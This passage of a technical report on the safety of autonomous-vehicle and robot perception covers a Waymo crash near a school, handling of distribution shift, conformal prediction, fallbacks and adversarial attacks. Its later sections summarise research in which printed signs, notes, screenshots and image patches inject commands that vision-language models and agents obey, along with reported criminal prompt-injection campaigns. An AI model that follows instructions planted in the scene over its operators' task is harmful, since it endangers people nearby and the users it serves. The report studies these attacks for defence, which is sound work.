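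Waymo's own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also cites a peer-reviewed model in which a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A collision at 6 mph involves less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so if the model is right, the car's faster reaction made a large difference.

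Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, objects that Waymo's comparison starts too late. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a careful driver would have expected children to appear during school drop-off and adjusted to that risk before one did. He likens the comparison to Waymo's NIEON model, which represents a sober driver whose eyes are always on the conflict.

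NIEON is a demanding test of reactions. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that no real population of drivers performs that well, since everyone looks away at times. The model also gets whichever result is best among braking, swerving left and swerving right, without having to choose in advance. But Waymo's tests with it cover only responses to another road user's surprising action. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) distinguishes a "competent" driver from a "careful" one, who perceives risk in time; NIEON measures competence much better than care.

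Waymo's own figures imply that its car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had approached at 15 mph instead of 17. Braking equally hard over the same distance always takes the same amount off the square of the speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes off 17² − 6² = 253, which is enough to stop a car travelling at 15.9 mph. The model human slows from 17 to 14 mph, which takes off 17² − 14² = 93, so an attentive person who had already slowed to 9 mph would also have stopped in time.

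This calculation assumes that the girl appeared at the same distance from the car. A slower car would also have given her more time to cross, and she had almost made it, since the car hit her near the headlight on the far side. Waymo's comparison is good evidence that its car reacted quickly, but weak evidence that a careful driver would have hit her.

It is unclear whether the car broke the speed limit. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, thinks it was probably going faster than 15 mph before it left the zone with the lower limit. But it had just turned from a stop sign and may have reached 17 mph only after leaving that zone.

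Federal regulators are asking the question Koopman raised. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the time of day and the other children and crossing guard nearby. The agency later asked what paths the car had predicted for other road users and how Waymo's cars detect children and groups of children. Waymo's answers are blank in the public copy of its reply. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Axios for *Robot vs. human* (2026) that Waymo should release its video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged. That footage would help show whether the car had a child to track or only a gap between two cars.

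### What to assume about places the car cannot see

A planner that treats hidden space as empty will sometimes drive too fast to stop. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation with a stationary vehicle hidden behind the crest of a hill. A planner that accounted only for visible obstacles couldn't stop in time once the vehicle came into view. The paper's own planner calculates every position a possible hidden road user could reach and always keeps an emergency stop available. It slowed down before the crest whether or not anything was behind it.

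This works for a hill because the hidden vehicle can't be closer than the crest. Parked cars are harder because a child could step out from between them at any distance. Suppose a car needs half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. To stop for a child who steps out 5 metres ahead, it can travel at no more than 5.8 metres per second, or 13 mph. For a child 2 metres ahead, the limit is about 7 mph. A child could also step out directly in front of the bumper, so the only way to rule out a collision is not to drive past parked cars at all.

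The designers therefore have to estimate how likely a hidden person is. Passing 100 metres of parked cars takes 9 seconds at 25 mph and 17 seconds at 13 mph. Eight extra seconds is an acceptable delay outside a school at drop-off time, but slowing to 13 mph along 10 kilometres of quiet streets at night would add 14 minutes. To tell these cases apart, the perception system has to report signs that people may be about to appear, such as a crossing guard, an opening door or a queue of cars outside a school.

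A car can move sideways, away from parked cars, to gain time to respond without delaying its trip. A child running at 2.8 metres per second takes 0.36 seconds to cross a one-metre gap between a parked car and the path of a passing car. If the gap is two metres, the passing car has twice as long to respond.

An end-to-end system has to learn this caution from examples. If every recording in which the driver slows down also contains a visible pedestrian, the network can learn to slow down only when it detects one. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this with pairs of simulated scenes, one in which an adult or child walks out from a hidden area and one in which nobody does. The expert driver that the network copies slows down in the same way in both until the moment the pedestrian would appear, so the network has to learn to slow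 down for the hidden area itself.

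## Handling conditions the training did not cover

A vision system will eventually encounter a scene unlike any in its training data, no matter how many scenes its team records or simulates. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classifies these shifts by what changes.

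In covariate shift, the same things look different, as when snow covers a road. In label shift, things look the same but some become more common or rarer. In concept shift, the same image requires a different answer. For example, a driver at a red light may turn right in most of the United States, but not in New York City unless a sign allows it, although the two junctions can look identical. A network may also meet new objects, such as a fallen fridge, for which the right answer may not be among the categories it can choose from.

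A change in how often each kind of object appears is the easiest new condition to correct for, if someone knows the new rate. Suppose one in ten roadside figures in the training data is a cyclist, and a well-calibrated network gives an unclear figure a 50 percent probability of being one. The prior odds were 1:9, so the evidence in the image must favour a cyclist by nine to one. In a city where three in ten figures are cyclists, the odds become 9 × 3/7, or 27:7, which is a probability of 79 percent. The team can make this correction without retraining the network, but no formula this simple corrects for changes in appearance, such as those caused by snow.

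### How much accuracy a shift costs

Classifiers used to lose a lot of accuracy from even a very small shift in the images. ImageNet is a collection of labelled web photos that researchers long used to compare classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set by repeating the original process, with photos from the same website and a similar period. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9 percent on the original test set to 72.2 percent on the new one.

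Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new photos were a little harder. When they used only the easiest candidate photos, scores almost returned to their original level. If the drop had come from researchers tuning their models to the old test photos, the newest models should have lost the most, since they had gone through the most tuning. They tended to lose slightly less than older models.

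Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, damaged the original test photos in 15 ways, including noise, blur and artificial snow, at five strengths each. ResNet-50 made on average 77 percent as many errors on them as AlexNet, a much older network, compared with 55 percent on clean photos, so its relative advantage was smaller on the damaged photos. ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints, was harder still. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) found that cropping the photos to the objects helped a lot but left accuracy at least 15 percent below that on ImageNet.

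Models trained on much larger image collections lose less accuracy. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a simple classifier built on its backbone scores 88.4 percent on the original ImageNet photos and 81.4 percent on the second set, where the trend among the 2019 models would have predicted about 78 percent. On ObjectNet the classifier scores 79.0 percent, compared with 66.4 percent for one built on the predecessor, DINOv2. A detector built on DINOv3 scores 65.6 on COCO and 66.4 on a set that shows the same classes in six unfamiliar settings. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but there is no sign of a large loss.

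Some of this improvement may come from a wider range of training images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that huge web collections already contain blurred and badly compressed photos, so the distortions in the old tests are no longer new to these models. They invented six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photo from bent vertical strips, and tested 58 models and 19 people on them. The best models matched the best people on three and clearly beat them on the other three. This is good evidence of real progress, at least in naming an object from a list of 16 classes.

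Vision-language models can lose more accuracy from mild changes to an image than from severe ones. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine openly available models on altered images from a general test of perception. Severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 percentage points on average, while a mild "frosted glass" blur that a person might hardly notice lowered them by 8.1. The worst alterations, which included resampling and stretching the image, lowered scores by up to 34 points. That largest loss, in Molmo2-8B, removed 70 percent of the advantage the model gained from having an image at all. Turning the image upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 kinds of severe damage. Engineers should therefore test the resizing software between the camera and the model as carefully as they test the effects of bad weather.

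Models that control robots are also vulnerable to unfamiliar conditions. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) compared methods on a benchmark with four kinds of visual change. The best method completed 69.1 percent of tasks, and the next best completed 57.7 percent. *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (2026) tested navigation models on real robots in snow, and two of the models falsely signaled arrival and stopped early. More training can't solve every case, because a model can't recover what fog or murky water has removed from the image, as *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (2026) notes.

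### Noticing an unfamiliar input

A low confidence score is the simplest warning sign. Checking it takes almost no computation and catches many errors, but a network can also assign high confidence to something that was not in its training data, like the fridge that received a softmax probability of 84 percent for "car".

An image can become unusual in many ways without lowering a network's confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives a geometric reason. A standard vision transformer describes an image with 768 features, which the confidence score condenses into one number. Near any given image, only one direction of change in the features moves that number noticeably. Small changes in the 767 directions at right angles to it leave the score almost unchanged.

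A system can instead measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Suppose 99 percent of images from familiar conditions lie within 4 units of their nearest training image. The system can then treat any image further away as unfamiliar. At ten images a second, it will raise a false alarm about every ten seconds unless it waits for several unfamiliar images in a row.

Distance fails when a misleading image looks typical. A life-size photo of a cyclist on the back of a van may have nearly the same features as a real cyclist. Distance cannot reveal a change of rules at all, because the red light in New York looks like any other red light. Harmless edits could also make a familiar scene look unfamiliar. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, found that compression and changes in brightness altered the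 features of six large models.

These detectors also have blind spots. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied subtle foreign marks in images, using 11,355 examples that they annotated by color. Detectors generally found a mark more easily when it resembled the part of the image that the classifier relied on. The choice of layer may also matter. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that features from the middle of a network became more useful for classification as images grew less familiar, so a detector that uses only the last layer may be using the wrong features.

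Shin and Kim find that distance methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs are worse than plain confidence scores at identifying a classifier's mistakes. Their method, CANARY, first removes the main directions in which the features vary, since the confidence score already reflects most of that information. It then measures how far the remaining features are from those of correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines this distance with the confidence score. The combination did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests, but the gains can be tiny. For two versions of the same network, the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one rose by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points.

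Another approach is to train several networks and check whether they disagree. If five networks are each wrong on 2 percent of images, and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong on about three images in a billion. But networks trained on the same images tend to learn the same shortcuts. If 1 percent of images contain a clue that misleads all five, they will be unanimously wrong on at least 1 in 100 images.

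A separate monitor can watch the whole system for signs of trouble, such as a robot's wheels turning while the camera image stays still. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) points out that some monitors learn only from normal operation, although teams can often collect examples of failures to train on as well. A monitor that uses the same camera as the main system may fail on the same images, and one trained on known failures may not detect a new kind.

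### Vision-language models as robot monitors

General-purpose models seem suited to unfamiliar conditions because their training covered so many kinds of scene. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (November 2026), Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues tested three of these models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, on 25 recordings of robots moving indoors and through crowds. The models had to label each of 34,912 moments as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. They received 2 to 32 recent camera images, with or without data on the robot's motion and its distance from obstacles. None had been trained for the task.

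The correct labels came mostly from measured distances. In one set of recordings, for example, a situation counted as unsafe if a person was closer than 0.6 metres, and as potentially unsafe if a person was between 0.6 and 1.2 metres away.

The highest accuracy was 73.4 percent, barely better than the 71.6 percent a program would get by always answering "safe". No version recognised more than 1.06 percent of the unsafe moments, or about 15 out of 1,419. The models weren't given the distance limits, so some of their errors may reflect a different definition of "unsafe". Farooq and colleagues also suggest that images may be blurred or blocked at contact, and that a warning beforehand is more useful anyway.

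They therefore counted "potentially unsafe" as a warning and checked its timing before 86 unsafe events. A warning was in time if it left the robot enough time to react and stop, and too early if it came more than five seconds before the last moment when the robot could still do so. The table shows three of the 24 versions they tested this way.

| Warning | InternVL, 2 images | InternVL, 6 images | Qwen, 24 images and sensor data |
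|---|---|---|---|
| In time | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| Too early | 49 | 51 | 43 |
| Too late | 11 | 15 | 8 |
| Missed | 7 | 2 | 22 |

The miss rate therefore ranged from 2 to 26 percent, but the version with the fewest misses raised many false alarms. Farooq and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for the warnings, though their accuracy figures imply a minimum. InternVL with six images labelled 54.3 percent of all moments correctly. Even if it was wrong about every moment that wasn't safe, it must have mislabelled at least 24 percent of the safe ones. The same calculation gives a minimum of 8 percent for the version with two images.

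InternVL's confidence didn't help separate good warnings from bad. When it received 26 or more images and no sensor data, it was markedly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Qwen's confidence was a better guide. These are small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may do better. The recordings also can't show whether the robots would have avoided trouble by acting on the warnings.

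### Answers that come as sets

Conformal prediction lets a model return a set of answers when it is too uncertain to give just one. The sets are built to contain the right answer at a rate the designer picks in advance, such as 80 percent.

The method needs some labelled images that the model hasn't trained on. Suppose there are nine, and the model gives their correct labels probabilities of 97, 92, 90, 81, 74, 60, 48, 25 and 10 percent. For a target of 80 percent, the designer multiplies 0.8 by 10, which is one more than the number of images, to get 8, and takes the eighth-highest probability, 25 percent. For each new image, the model then returns every label with a probability of at least 25 percent.

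If the model assigns a new image 90 percent for "car", 6 for "pedestrian" and 4 for "sign", the set contains only "car". If it assigns another image 50 percent for "pedestrian", 38 for "sign" and 12 for "car", the set contains both "pedestrian" and "sign", and a cautious planner will treat the object as a pedestrian.

The guarantee holds even if the probabilities are not calibrated. If the new image comes from the same source as the nine, the probability assigned to its correct label is equally likely to fall anywhere in the combined ranking of ten. 80 percent of the time, it ranks in the top eight, so the set includes the correct label. Statisticians call the same-source assumption exchangeability, meaning that reordering the ten images would not change their joint probability.

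The promised rate is an average over all objects. If 95 percent of objects are cars, a system can reach 90 percent overall by covering 92 percent of the cars and only 52 percent of the pedestrians. Near a school where half the objects are pedestrians, the same system's rate drops to 72 percent, even if the cars and pedestrians look the same as before. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that a change in class frequencies breaks the guarantee just as a change in appearance does. Calibrating each class separately would protect against this change, but it takes more labelled examples of pedestrians.

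*Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) found that prediction sets meant to include the right answer 90 percent of the time fell short of that rate on nearly all the alternative ImageNet tests, and often even on mildly damaged images. Some methods respond to unfamiliar images by returning larger sets. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) found that one such method kept its rate of including the right answer up this way, while another that favours small sets missed the right answer more often. Larger sets at least show uncertainty, which gives a planner that receives "car, pedestrian or sign" a reason to slow down.

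Newly labelled images from the new conditions can restore the guarantee. If conditions drift gradually, *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that giving recent examples more weight limits how much the guarantee weakens. Neither method helps in the first minute of an unexpected snowstorm, before any images of it have been labelled.

### Choosing a fallback

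The first protection is to restrict the places, weather, speeds and situations in which a system is approved to operate. Each limit must be based on something the system can measure, and must leave enough time to leave before conditions exceed it. If light rain can become heavy in five minutes and the next exit is eight minutes away, a car that waits for heavy rain before leaving the highway will have to drive through it to reach the exit. Regulators sometimes impose limits after an incident, as a later section describes. Restrictions make surprises rarer but can't prevent all of them, since an object such as a fridge can fall onto an approved road in fine weather.

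When a surprise does occur, slowing down gives the system more time to respond. A car that detects an unfamiliar object 100 metres ahead reaches it in 3.3 seconds at 30 metres per second and in 6.7 seconds at half that speed, so it can take twice as many pictures. But the slower car also becomes an obstacle to the traffic behind it, which approaches at a relative speed of 15 metres per second if it is still travelling at 30.

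Stopping can be even more dangerous. The two cars in the path of the Ford in Philadelphia were stationary in a highway lane, and both of their drivers died. Suppose a vehicle comes up behind a stopped car every ten seconds, and one driver in 10,000 fails to notice it. Waiting there for ten minutes carries a 0.6 percent risk of a crash. The car should creep to the shoulder if doing so carries a 0.1 percent risk, but it should stop where it is if its cameras have failed and creeping carries a 5 percent risk.

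A fallback aims for a stable state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. It has to suit the machine. A drone with several rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs low, so it also needs somewhere safe to land. The machine also needs some perception to reach a stable state. A car that plans to pull over in fog should already have the shoulder's location, or have a sensor that can still find it.

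Needless fallbacks cause problems too, and accuracy scores don't always show them. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model's confidence falls from 90 to 60 percent when the image changes, but its answer is still right. A system that requires 80 percent confidence would then reject a correct answer, and a car might stop for no reason. Asking a person for help avoids some of these stops if the person can answer before the car has to act.

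### Retraining without losing old abilities

Retraining begins with finding examples. Waymo gives 51,000 rides a day in California, so a situation that comes up once in 100,000 rides occurs about 15 times a month. A smaller company might wait years to see that many.

Artificial tests that take little effort can help a team decide what to examine in the real world. Wei and colleagues damaged images digitally and ranked them by how much probability 44 classifiers still assigned to the correct answers. They then tested photographs of the images on screens and on paper. Under mild conditions, the fifth of the images ranked riskiest contained 67 percent of the failures on screens and 45 percent on paper. When the ranking used the models' confidence on the undamaged images instead, the riskiest fifth contained 58 and 36 percent.

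A fix may also work only for the condition it targets. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training a network on one type of blur wasn't enough to make it handle other types.

Retraining can damage what a network already does well, which is called catastrophic forgetting when the damage is severe. Training on new images changes the same weights that handle the old ones, and a loss calculated only on the new images doesn't penalise mistakes on the old ones. When Li, Klein and colleagues retrained a large model on their six distortions, its accuracy on photos covered with stickers rose from 24.6 to 67.4 percent, but its accuracy on ordinary photos fell from 99.8 to 99.2 percent. That drop quadrupled the error rate on the kind of picture the model would process most often.

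Mixing old images into the new training data reduces forgetting. The team should also compare the two versions image by image. Suppose the old version was right on 990 of 1,000 test images and the new one is right on 992. The new version may have corrected seven errors and introduced five. If those five errors are missed pedestrians, the team shouldn't release the update.

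## Protecting the system against images made to deceive it

An adversarial input is an image or object that someone has deliberately altered to make a system err. The alteration may be too faint for a person to notice, or it may be as visible as a sheet of paper with an instruction printed on it. A system's accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to how well it will handle adversarial inputs, because attackers choose images that are likely to make it fail.

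### Why tiny changes add up

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a barely perceptible change to a picture could make a network misclassify it. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different pictures, so an attacker doesn't always need access to the target network.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε. Raising the inputs that have positive weights and lowering those that have negative weights pushes the total in one direction, so the score moves by

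εmn

where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If they run from 0 to 1, ε is 1/255 (one step of brightness) and m is 0.01, the score moves by about 5.9. That multiplies the odds of an answer by more than 360, which is enough to raise its probability from 10 to 98 percent.

Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.015, because its many small effects mostly cancel out. A network can therefore handle a grainy photo correctly and still fail on an image with a change that nobody can see.

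Real networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that attacks based on this idea worked on them too. One network misclassified 89.4 percent of altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent, so a confidence threshold would have caught few of the errors. These changes were much larger than 1/255, though people could still read the digits. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the explanation directly and found that networks were less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions. The formula shows how small changes can add up, but it isn't a full account of deep networks.

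Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that attacks exploit patterns that help classify pictures but that a tiny change can reverse. They slightly altered each training photo in CIFAR-10, a set of very small photos in ten classes, so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then labelled the photo with that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, such as "cat" on a photo of a dog.

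A new network trained only on these photos classified 63.3 percent of ordinary test photos correctly. Normal training gave 95.3 percent, and guessing would give 10 percent. The faint changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in photos of real cats. Different networks can learn the same patterns, which would explain why one attack can mislead several of them.

Other researchers doubt that fragile features explain every attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a truly useful feature should also help a network learn general-purpose representations, and that fragile features fail this test. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, find that some attacks use fragile features and others exploit blind spots of one particular network. When the researchers flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recolored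 images from blind-spot attacks, which were made to mislead only one network, about 86 percent regained their correct labels, compared with 4.5 percent of ordinary attack images.

### From image files to road signs

In a typical laboratory attack, researchers edit the pixel values in an image file. Someone attacking a car's vision system usually has to alter an object that the camera will record from changing distances and angles.

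In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a research classifier report a different sign, chosen in advance, in 100 percent of laboratory images and 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that such patterns fooled a system only from a small range of distances. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that the stop sign stickers didn't fool the leading detectors of the time, which had to find the sign in a whole scene.

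Distance removes detail from an image. With the 2,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a mark 2 centimetres wide covers 4 pixels at 10 metres but less than one at 50 metres, where it blends into its surroundings. Viewing the sign from 60 degrees to one side halves the mark's width in the image. An attacker can design a pattern for many views at once, but it still tends to work less well on physical objects than in simulation. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car succeeded 66 to 73 percent of the time across various distances and angles, less often than in simulation.

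Commercial cars were harder to fool than research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published methods for hiding stop signs and speed limit signs on four recent car models from popular brands. Of 30 combinations of method, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two, both against the same car's stop sign detection, worked in all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers, which had tested whether the attacks transferred to research models.

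One likely reason is that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after the researchers had shown it for one second and hidden it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign. If it works 90 percent of the time at each of 20 independent moments, it works at all 20 only 12 percent of the time. Memory makes it easier to fool the car with a fake sign, because the attack has to work only once. If it has a 10 percent chance of working at each of the 20 moments, it has an 88 percent chance of working at least once.

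Wang and colleagues tested their attacks on cars driven at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, but at 30 mph it takes less than 4 seconds. A faster car has fewer chances to detect the sign, so hiding the sign from its vision system might be easier in normal traffic. The researchers developed the attacks on other models, without access to the cars' software.

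Later steps in a driving system can also compensate for detection errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks made more than 70 percent of detections fail but had no effect on a full system with tracking, planning and control. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking makes attacks harder but doesn't stop carefully designed ones.

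End-to-end systems have also failed in simulation. In *AD²* (2026), disturbing only some of the camera frames made driving much worse. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a vehicle ahead displayed changing patterns that diverted the simulated car to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The attack also worked on a small physical car, but neither result shows how often it would work on a commercial one.

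A second sensor helps if the attack affects only the first and the system gives the second enough weight. In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) changed only the camera image and made objects disappear from the output of a model that combined camera and lidar data. An attacker can also target both sensors, because an object's shape affects both the camera image and the lidar data. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) reports success rates above 90 percent with specially shaped objects. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), researchers have since used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar at once. Extra sensors may therefore help less against deliberate attacks than against glare.

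### Commands written in the scene

Ordinary writing in an image can also mislead vision-language models. The model receives the image and the user's request in the same format, which does not reliably separate instructions from evidence. Training can teach the model to give the user's words priority, but no separate part of the model enforces this learned tendency. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes the same weakness in robots that use separate software to read signs. The weakness remains because the software adds the signs' words to the observations that the language model receives along with its task.

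Some writing should affect what a system does, so ignoring all writing would be a poor defense. A delivery robot should obey a sign that says the floor is wet, and a car should obey a temporary sign that closes a lane. The model has to determine which writing to obey, using the same network that the writing can influence.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether printed signs could make a small robot car keep going when it should have stopped for an obstacle. With no sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the car to go on in about 4 percent of images. A sign telling it to proceed raised this to 88 percent when placed on the obstacle and 93 percent when placed nearby. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 17 percent to 54 and 42 percent, respectively. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned a possible collision but still cited the sign as evidence that it was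 safe to move.

The wording of a sign mattered more than its design. In a simulated drone landing, signs with carefully chosen colors but poor wording misled GPT-4o 6 percent of the time. Better wording in a plain design raised the rate to 26 percent, and good wording with a good design raised it to 73 percent. Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the system's standing instructions and could test signs on the model beforehand, which would be harder with a well-protected commercial system.

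In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026), Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues photographed printed notes on a table and asked three models to plan how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables. The notes changed the plan as intended in 27.0 percent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that looked like simple labels never worked, but notes presented as coming from an operator or a safety system worked 57 to 80 percent of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the researchers worded the robot's task.

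In 99.9 percent of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The models generally read the words and followed them, so better text recognition wouldn't have helped. Qwen's lower rate of successful attacks may not reflect better judgement, since its explanations didn't mention the note in about 80 percent of the failed ones. A larger note might have worked better. No robot moved in these tests, and newer models may respond differently.

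Agents that read screens face the same problem, because anyone can send an email or buy an advertisement that appears in a screenshot. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) placed malicious instructions in 306 test cases built around copies of shopping, travel, news, email and messaging sites. The attacks deceived agents that controlled a whole computer up to 51 percent of the time on some sites, and browser agents up to 100 percent. Agents were more likely to follow an instruction that resembled their assigned task.

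An attack that fools the model doesn't always lead to an action. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used small image patches instead of readable commands. Across 600 cases, the patches made the model produce the output the attacker wanted 84.5 percent of the time, but changed something on the computer in 20.3 percent. The second figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use an agent, and one in five is still far too many if the action deletes files.

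### Deception outside research

Criminals have already tried to deceive AI agents. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October another security company, Barracuda, found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes criminals developing tools for such attacks.

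These cases show attackers' intent, but not how often agents obeyed. They also involve hidden text rather than altered pictures or road signs, and that text may never appear in a screenshot. Some widely reported attacks were research demonstrations. Sood's *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (2026) describes one in which a command in an image file misled coding assistants, and Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) traces four others, all on agents, to one shared flaw.

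Attacks on agents are probably a more urgent problem than attacks on cars. One hidden instruction can reach thousands of agents, and the sender can profit from a distance. An attack on a car requires someone to place an object on a particular road, and a vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can just remove the sign. But a pattern that fools one driverless taxi could fool every taxi with the same software, so a sudden series of crashes is possible even though such attacks have been rare so far.

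### Training against attacks

In adversarial training, software searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's loss, then trains the network on the altered image. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early test on handwritten digits, this cut the error rate under attack from 89.4 to 17.9 percent.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models published up to 2024 with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model classified 93.6 percent of unaltered photos correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary model. Some of the loss comes from differences in network design, but the robust CIFAR-10 models still scored 7.6 points lower on average than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. Under a standard attack that could change each color value by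 up to 8/255, the most robust CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell to 75.28 percent. On ImageNet, robust models scored between 26 and 64 percent under attack, even though the limit was only 4/255.

Whether robustness is worth the extra mistakes on ordinary images depends partly on how common attacks are. If every attack succeeds against the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 7 percent of images are attacks. Few cars or clinics will ever face that rate. A robust model may be worthwhile at a lower rate if attackers choose the moments when a mistake does most harm, since one missed stop sign can matter more than many mislabelled parked cars.

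Teams should also be wary of claims about new defences. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a retest of more than 50 defended models with a stronger set of attacks, which found most of them over 10 percentage points less robust than reported. As *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) points out, robustness to tiny changes doesn't give a network human-like categories. It also offers no clear protection against a printed command.

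### Guarantees from random noise

Certification gives a mathematical guarantee instead of a test result. In randomized smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image shifts all the noisy copies slightly, so it can change the classification of only a limited share of them.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the answer can't change while the total alteration is smaller than

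R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the noise strength, p₁ is the probability of the top class among the noisy copies, and p₂ is the runner-up's probability. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that, in practice, testers set p₂ to 1 − p₁, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. If the system can't establish that p₁ is at least 0.5, it gives no guarantee.

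The total alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all inputs. If a total of 0.64 is spread evenly over 150,528 inputs, each changes by less than half a step of brightness. Turning a single pixel from black to white takes a total of √3, or about 1.73, which is already over that limit, so this guarantee doesn't protect against a sticker.

More noise can extend the guarantee to larger changes in the image, but it also makes the image harder to classify. At σ = 0.5, the typical change to a pixel value is half the range from black to white. Smoothing also requires many runs of the network. At 11.8 milliseconds each, 100 runs one after another take 1.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 35 metres. Running them in parallel saves time but needs more hardware. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes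 that smoothing was nevertheless the first certification method to work at the scale of ImageNet.

### Checking inputs and limiting actions

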